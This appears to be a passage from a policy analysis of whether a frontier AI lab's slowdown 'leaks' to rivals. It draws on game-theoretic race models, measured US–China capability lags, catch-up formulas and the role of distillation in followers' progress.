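All the estimates based on compute shares assume that chips are a good guide to what a developer can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

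Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also reports that the earlier Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

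Many developers could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. About 32,000 H100s, working at 40% of their peak speed, could complete one in three months. Those chips amount to less than 2% of the compute that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or try out as many new ones. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's figures cover only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

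Developers also need compute to find better algorithms. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments and other research, not final training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A rival with few chips could copy such an algorithm exactly and still gain less from it than a developer with many.

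Part of what looks like progress in algorithms is better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs were ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. But a rival that obtains better data can improve its models without getting any chips from the lab that slowed down.

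Researchers disagree about how much compute contributed to Anthropic's recent speed. The independent evaluator METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Tadepalli replies that as a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab will also want more compute for their experiments. Allowing for that brings AI's share below half. METR's confident claim is about training compute and Tadepalli's reply is about compute for experiments, so both could be right that larger training runs were not the cause.

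Anthropic seems to think its methods would help rivals a good deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

If Kaplan is right, compute shares are a poor guide to how fast rivals already move. Meta had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025 but was still trying to catch up, so its share overstates the threat it posed. China's share probably understates its speed, because under the square-root rule, Chinese developers with a ninth of America's compute and equally good researchers would move at about a third of the American speed. Compute shares can still help estimate how many chips would change hands, but the models a rival has produced are a better guide to its speed.

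## Whether rivals choose to speed up or slow down

A slowdown can change rivals' pace even if they gain no chips, engineers or customers from it. When one lab slows, each of the others has a better chance of leading the market. A rival might push harder because the lead is within reach, or ease off because it is likely to win anyway and now has more to lose in a catastrophe. The slowdown also reduces a danger that all the labs share, which could affect how much risk a rival is willing to add.

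### What decides the direction

Gan's model of three competing labs shows how these motives combine. Each lab chooses a share of its compute to spend on capability research. It keeps to that share from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering until its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A larger share gets the lab to the finish sooner but adds danger. The lab picks the share with the highest expected payoff:

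*payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)*

The first term is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. *H* is the cumulative hazard, the danger from all three labs added up over time. The second term discounts the payoff for arriving after *T* months, at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. In the brackets, Π is a commercial prize that only one lab wins, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is the value of the business the lab keeps whether or not it wins.

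The chance of winning depends on the labs' arrival dates:

*p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)*

The constant κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan's value is 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

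Because the parts of the payoff are multiplied together, a lab weighs proportional gains and losses. Arriving a month earlier raises the part in brackets by a proportion of about

*κ × Πp(1 − p) ÷ (Πp + B)*

When one of three equal labs slows down, the chance of winning, *p*, rises from a third towards a half for each of the other two. This has two opposite effects. The product *p(1 − p)* rises, because a head start changes the odds most when the contest is close to even, and this encourages each rival to speed up. But *Πp + B* also rises, which encourages each rival to slow down. It already expects more of the prize, so a further increase in its chances is worth proportionally less, and it would lose more in a catastrophe.

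For a small cut by one of *N* equal labs, Gan shows that the others slow down if

*Π ÷ B > N(N − 2)*

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs the threshold is 0, so any prize makes the rival slow down. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times the rest of the business, with four labs more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. In a crowded industry, then, a small act of restraint is more likely to prompt a sprint.

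Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times *B*. This is the boundary between rivals speeding up and slowing down, so they barely react to a small cut. But if one of the three labs drops out, the expression for the contest's pull implies that the remaining two slow down whenever the prize is worth more than *B*.

In this model, the lower shared danger does not affect whether rivals speed up or slow down. It raises the value of going fast and of going slowly by the same proportion, so a rival's best speed stays the same. This result depends on the form of the payoff, and real labs might respond to a rival's caution by taking more risk themselves.

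### How much one lab's restraint achieves

Before any lab slows down, all three spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan then holds one lab at a lower share and works out what the others would choose. In the most extreme case, the restrained lab drops to 0.06%, the share that would be best for the three labs jointly if a common rule bound them all. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gan's figures.

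| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk, one lab restrained | Risk, common rule | Share of common rule's gain | Share of gain if rivals did not respond | Leakage in activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 20% | −0.60 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 24% | −0.27 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 26% | −0.20 |

The first row is the earlier case in which leakage was about −60% in activity and 73% in risk. The one-sided restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, while the common rule would lower it by 69.

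Almost all of that shortfall exists before rivals respond. Each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 6% chance to 0.06. If two labs carried on at full speed and one nearly stopped, the hazard would be the average of 1.39, 1.39 and 0.06, or about 0.95, which corresponds to a 61% chance. The restrained lab would have removed 14 of the 69 percentage points between 75% and 6%, or 20%. The rivals' slowdown raises that to 27%.

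Stopping one of three equally dangerous labs reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a third as much as stopping all three, because in many cases where that lab would have caused a catastrophe, one of the others would have caused one anyway.

The frontier hardly slows either. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, rivals that cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute reach the milestone in about 20 months instead of 18. The delay is small because progress rises only with the square root of research compute, and the labs' total compute doubles every six months. The restrained lab alone would take 69 months, a delay of 51. The rivals reduce that delay to two months, so leakage in frontier progress at this milestone is about 96%, even though they cut research's share of their compute by almost a third.

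When one lab nearly stops, the other two do not slow further because they are still competing with each other for the same prize. In the original race, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. With one lab nearly stopped, the threshold for the other two falls only to about 0.075. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the month, since delaying every lab equally leaves the contest unchanged.

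### Inputs that Gan assumes

These figures come from assumptions, not from estimates of how real labs behave. Gan takes the 75% risk, the 18-month period and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered the numbers only for illustration. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, the size of the prize and the 5% of compute that each lab spends on safety, then chooses κ so that 50% research is each lab's best choice when the others do the same. Gan therefore starts from a fast race and works out how strong the competition must be to produce it.

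The assumed danger affects leakage a good deal. In an alternative case, Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, and a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If instead one lab nearly stopped and its rivals did not respond, the risk would fall to about 18.5%. That reduction is 31% of the common rule's, compared with 20% in the main case, because dangers overlap less when each is smaller.

The labs also choose their research shares only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does, and a lab that has slowed cannot threaten to resume. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three labs to hold research at 0.06% would fail, because each would gain by breaking it. The pledge might be worth keeping if rivals could see a breach and respond.

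### When rivals can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Danger arises only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

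The outcome depends on the level of danger, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of danger at which racing forever from an even start would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the danger they actually face.

- If it is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, both firms race and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If it is between *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves.
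- If it is above *(1 − g)α*, restraint can still sustain itself but constant racing cannot.

Faster progress in safety widens the range in which restraint is possible, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth.

Under the restrained strategy, the leader may pause or move only as fast as safety allows, while the follower races until it catches up. The two firms then hold back together. A follower would race at first whether or not it intended to hold back later, so its racing after the leader slows doesn't show that it will race forever.

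A leader that slows down has to guess how the follower will respond. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's technology is level with safety, and the leader slows to match safety's pace. If the follower catches up and then does the same, neither firm ever creates any danger. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed. This small loss is enough to make the leader race from the start if it expects the follower to keep racing. The leader also races forever if safety is too far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would lower its payoff too much.

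Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose firms see each other's systems only when they are released, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can build a lead of *L(1 − g)* before its rival notices, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. With a six-month lag and *g* at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. When the danger is low, restraint fails even without a lag. In the middle range of danger, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, and when the danger is very high, it lasts whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag.

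### Stopping early, and waiting for proof

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, which assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from building new systems, not from running existing ones. A rival that sees the other firm stop compares the profit from going further with the added danger. It stops immediately if the danger is greater, and otherwise continues alone until the danger outweighs the profit.

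Leakage in this model therefore depends on when the leader stops. If the leader stops early, the rival continues because it can still profit from further progress, but if the leader stops close to the dangerous point, the rival stops too. This gives a lab some reason to save its lead for later, although this strategy requires both firms to recognise when they have reached that point.

If news of a stop travels slowly, a rival may not copy it in time. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the rival's progress continues to endanger both. If the news is slow enough, both firms could race forever, even if each would stop on seeing the other stop.

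When firms doubt each other's willingness to stop, faster news of a stop can make them less likely to stop. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some chance of never being willing to stop. In their numerical example, suppose that a unit of time is one year and that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes three years on average, the firms may either stop together or race forever. If it takes one year, both race in every outcome, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

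An 8% chance is very low trust, and the example works only because the assumed danger is enormous. But a rival would also be tempted to wait for proof at other levels of trust, so one that intends to follow may continue at full speed for a while, which would look the same as a refusal.

### Why a laggard may not follow a leader

A long lead makes it safer for a country to pause, but can make its rival less willing to pause too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach this result in a model of two countries that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but winning by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe for both countries, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The decisive quantity is *C*, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of winning safely.

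The model has four kinds of outcome:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Under the model's formulas, the leader can be willing to pause at a much lower value of *C* than the laggard. Suppose the loser of the race gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1). If the two countries are level, each will join the other's pause when *C* is at least 1.6. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The laggard joins only if *C* is at least 3.7, so between those values the leader pauses alone.

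The laggard is less willing to pause because a pause would lock in its likely defeat, whereas racing against a paused leader gives it a much better chance. It becomes more willing when defeat is less damaging. If the loser still receives 30% of the value of winning, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.7 to about 2.3. An American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could therefore reduce leakage if China believed it.

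Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are currently limited but becoming more likely, because governments and the public have grown more worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly from Western countries and international summits, so it doesn't settle whether a Chinese leadership would put *C* above or below its threshold. In Subversion, that judgement determines whether the American pause leaks. The model lets each country choose only once, so it leaves out the possibility that the leader pauses, then resumes when the laggard doesn't follow.

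### Whether China would copy an American slowdown

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the hopeful view that a country makes its opponent substantially less likely to race by not racing itself, because racing would convince the opponent that it must race too. The paper adds that a country that isn't racing can influence its opponent through diplomacy or deterrence. It describes the situation as a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is best for both sides but a side that holds back alone gets its worst outcome.

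Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a country a payoff of 5 if neither it nor its opponent races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its opponent races. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the opponent also holds back is above one in three. But they warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-in-three figure is only illustrative. They also do not estimate how much less likely the opponent would be to race if the country held back, which is the number a leakage estimate needs.

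The AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow an American slowdown for its own safety, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. It proposes that the United States adjust as evidence comes in, matching similar Chinese regulation and relaxing its own limits if China accelerates. This resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. It gives China a reason to follow that a permanent, unconditional American limit would not, as long as China can see what American labs are doing and believes they would speed up again.

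Chinese reactions so far give little sign that China would copy a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

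Neither reaction clearly shows whether China would match a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the same essay included demands that Washington stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Beijing could object to those demands whatever it thought of a slower pace.

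Chinese advisers rejected the slowdown more directly at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remark from the South China Morning Post. Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. That position would allow China to copy American safety testing but not a limit on the speed of development.

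Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explained why he carries on in a September blog post, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He wrote that if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He reasoned like a participant in a stag hunt who expects everyone else to race. If one American lab slowed down, his expectation would change little because he could still point to all the others, but a halt across the whole American industry would be harder to dismiss.

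In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts described both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China, but also called for more coordination between major economies. The article quotes US House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Politicians in each country can therefore cite the other as a reason not to slow down first.

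All of these are responses to a proposal, and no Chinese official has yet had to respond to an actual American halt. Governments also have reasons to sound unyielding before a negotiation, and the foreign ministry reacted in September, days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. Even so, these responses give little reason to assume that China would slow down. An estimate for the United States should start with Chinese developers carrying on as before, with a matching slowdown and a deliberate sprint as alternatives to test.

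## How far followers trail and how much they depend on the leader

If rivals carry on as before while the leader stops, leakage in frontier progress depends on how soon the nearest rival catches up. A rival catches up sooner if it starts close behind, and if it can keep its speed without a leader to learn from. Benchmarks give a rough measure of how far behind a rival is, but nobody has yet measured how much its speed depends on the leader.

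### Measured lags

The leading American labs are so close that their order changes from one test to another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they were almost level at rewriting software in another programming language (80% and 78%). Mythos Preview was well ahead at turning software flaws into working attacks (57% to 41%), while GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on a set of hacking puzzles (71% to 66%).

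*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in July the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released a month apart, differed by one point on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with the higher scoring 60. This fits Amodei's judgement that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped alone that summer, its lead over the other would probably have been no more than a month or two.

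China is further behind. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Using a similar method, CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper gave a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about level with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. On hacking tasks it matched a Claude model from four months earlier.

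Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found much the same. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

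In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American ones at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* noted that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 failed in all 41 attempts to gain the ability to run its own code on a target, whereas the best American models succeeded in about 20.

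Open-weight models trail closed models by a similar amount, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January at four months, up from three in an October 2025 estimate.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of benchmark can change the estimated lag several-fold. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, estimates that K3 trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI but by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index. That index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is unusually strong.

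Developers can also train models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each one, the team recorded when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. The team thinks the gap is probably even larger on real work.

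CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on an unpublished CAISI software test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. K3 is a partial counterexample because it came second on a fully private test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Private tests can also exaggerate a lag, because testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well.

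Small differences in scores do not imply short lags. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the best US and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford's AI Index. Strong models all score about the same on an easy test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both got 99% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the checks in the unpublished software test, while Mythos Preview passed 80%.

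Even on one index, converting points into months is uncertain. Open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not four. One likely reason for the mismatch is that progress comes in jumps. A strong closed model widens the gap in points on the day it appears, but does not immediately change the gap in months.

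Release dates are also a poor guide to what labs have in-house. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. American labs also test their models more thoroughly before release than Chinese labs do, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of their lead. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the American delay alone could overstate how much to add to the measured lead.

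Time horizon measurements would be a useful check, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has limited capacity to make them and skips some releases. A commenter on the LessWrong post says the last Chinese model METR measured was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025, which had a time horizon of 58 minutes. That was about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier.

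The AI Futures Project judges that the American lead over China is four to eight months. This fits most of the measurements, though private tests suggest a lead near or above eight months. All of these measurements were made before the autumn, when the American labs released stronger models.

### From lag to catch-up time

A follower six months behind might take more than six months to catch up if the leader stopped, since it would no longer have a leader to learn from.

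scaling01's forecast doesn't settle this either. It has Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after the American release, but the forecast extends a trend from years in which Chinese labs always had a moving leader to learn from.

Gan's model of two countries separates the follower's progress into own research and diffusion. In the simplest version, own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, every month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap, *G*. The follower's progress in a month is therefore

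*a + δG*

Suppose the follower has been keeping pace with the leader. Its raw lag, *L*, is the gap divided by its speed, and its diffusion share, *d*, is the part of that speed that comes from the leader:

*L = G ÷ (a + δG)*

*d = δG ÷ (a + δG)*

*δ* is the diffusion share *d* divided by the lag *L* in months, so a follower six months behind with a diffusion share of 0.8 closes about 13% of the gap through diffusion each month.

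When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink at the follower's full speed. As it shrinks, there is less left to copy, so diffusion slows down and own research has to do more of the work. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives

*catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. From the definition of *d*, the expression inside the logarithm equals 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). Replacing *δ* with *d ÷ L* then gives a formula that needs only the raw lead and the diffusion share:

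*catch-up time = L × (−ln(1 − d)) ÷ d*

| Diffusion share | Catch-up time, 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

If the leader is six months ahead and the diffusion share is 0.8, the follower starts at the leader's old speed. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months but needs another six to close the rest, because it gradually slows to a fifth of its original speed.

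The formula also applies to the first section's example of a one-year pause by a leader six months ahead. With no diffusion, leakage is 50%. If half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the follower catches up after 8.3 months and then advances the frontier at half speed for the remaining 3.7 months. This adds about 1.8 months of normal progress, so leakage is about 15%.

### An inferred diffusion share

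In Gan's full model, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this share as the value that would make two of the AI Futures Project's judgements true: that the lead is about six months, and that China would need about a year to catch up. The 81% is not a measurement, and it can't serve as evidence for the one-year estimate because Gan used that estimate to calculate it.

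The inferred diffusion share also depends heavily on judgements about the lead and the catch-up time. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the simple formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one, so the AI Futures Project's own range for the lead produces most of the plausible shares. If the lead is six months but China would need only eight months to catch up, the share falls to about 45%.

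Unlike the simple model, the full model assumes that research speeds up over time, because compute doubles every six months and better AI makes researchers more productive. A follower's own research therefore gets faster even after the leader stops. A later attempt to catch up also takes less time. If both countries paused for a year and the follower then secretly restarted, it would close the original gap in 8.6 months instead of 12.

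Gan also varies the strength of the follower's own research while keeping the six-month lag. In the table, a speed of 1.00 means the follower's own research would be as fast as the leader's at the same date and level of capability.

| Speed of follower's own research | Diffusion share at the start | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 |
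| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 |

A follower with half of the leader's compute has a speed of 0.71, which is enough to stay six months behind without copying anything, because the leader had that much compute six months earlier. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in less time than its raw lag, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

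This table allows a rough check on the one-year estimate. Gan's main case uses a speed of 0.13, which is equivalent to the follower having 1.7% as much compute for its own research as the leader. Parrack's estimate of the two countries' compute puts China at 11% of the US level. If China devotes the same share of its compute to research as the US does, its speed would be about a third. That speed falls between the table's second and third rows, which implies a diffusion share of a little over half and a catch-up time of about eight and a half months.

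The compute available to a single Chinese developer could be smaller. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would need about ten months by the same method. The estimate would reach 12 months only if the developer's researchers were less productive than American ones or it used less of its compute for research.

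### How far a leader can slow without being overtaken

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. To see why, let the leader advance by *v* a month. The gap grows by *v* and shrinks by *a + δG*, so it settles where these are equal:

*resting gap = (v − a) ÷ δ*

If *v* is larger than *a*, the resting gap is above zero and the follower never overtakes the leader. If *v* is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

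With the six-month lead and a diffusion share of 0.8, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's normal speed. A leader that drops to half speed stays ahead permanently, but the gap shrinks from six months of normal progress towards 2.25. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in 6.9 months, rather than the 12.1 it would have taken from the full lead. A partial slowdown can therefore cause no leakage while it lasts but still use up much of the time for which the leader could later stop without being caught.

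In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends 50% of its compute on capability research, but the threshold for keeping its lead is just 0.86%. A leader that spent 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute on safety, would lose its lead after about 20 months. The threshold is low because Gan assumes that the follower's own research is very weak. If that research ran at a third of the leader's speed instead, the threshold would be 5.6% under the same formula.

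The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% is well above Gan's threshold but slightly below the threshold for the stronger follower. The group expects the safety research to improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would, but companies would have to publish it, so Chinese developers could use much of it too.

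### What followers take from leaders

Distillation is probably the most valuable thing that Chinese developers currently get from American ones. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, this cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on one science benchmark and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the reduction is several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold shortage of compute but not remove it.

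A follower needs little data to distil a leader's model, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

But distillation works much less well when the copying model is small. R1 itself scored 80% on a high-school mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Developers also need reinforcement learning to produce strong reasoning in many settings, so a follower has to build its own training environments even if it has plenty of answers to copy.

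Followers learn from published methods too, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, the first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

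Followers could keep copying the leader's methods for a good while after the leader stopped, as Gan's model assumes. A new training run can take three months even for a developer that understands a method on the day of its release, and the leader may have unpublished methods that reach followers much later.

Staff who change jobs carry knowledge between American labs, but they probably carry less to China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers also move from smaller labs to larger ones, so leaders learn from followers.

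Stolen weights could close the gap overnight, which the smooth formula does not capture. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, and that China might therefore get superhuman AI right after the United States. After the theft, the follower would still have to do its own research to advance the frontier.

### What followers invent themselves

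Chinese developers also invent methods of their own. Epoch AI names two from DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to run, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. K3 has a new architecture, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says that the changes gave about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. One of those changes, a new way of connecting a model's layers, matched the usual design with 20% less training compute in Moonshot's own experiments.

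Chinese labs also learn from one another. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, argues that openly releasing models and code lets them innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. An American halt would not cut off this exchange, so an estimate for the United States as a whole should count it as part of China's own research, even though each Chinese lab is learning from others.

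These inventions show that China does a fair amount of original research, but they don't show how fast it would progress on its own. Epoch AI points out that the most important advances of recent years, including reasoning models and the transformer architecture behind nearly all language models, came from OpenAI and Google. It expects labs with more compute to keep making more discoveries because they can run more experiments.

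### Tests that could measure the diffusion share

The most direct test of what distillation adds would be to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with a leader's outputs in the training data and once without, and compare the results. Repeating the test at several model sizes would help, since the benefit depends heavily on size. The test would not measure what the developer had learned from papers, former employees and the leader's example.

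Gan's equation suggests another test. If diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap, followers should advance faster when they are further behind. Suppose the usual gap is 8 ECI points and both sides gain 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. If the gap doubled, a follower with a diffusion share of 0.8 would speed up to 2.1 points a month, while one with a share of 0.2 would reach only 1.4. An analyst could compare past gains with past gaps to see which share fits better.

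In practice the data may be too noisy. The preliminary ECI score that scaling01 calculated for K3 has a 90% interval more than four points wide, which is nearly four months of normal progress. There are also few Chinese frontier models to compare, and a follower that speeds up after falling behind may have done so because it bought more chips.

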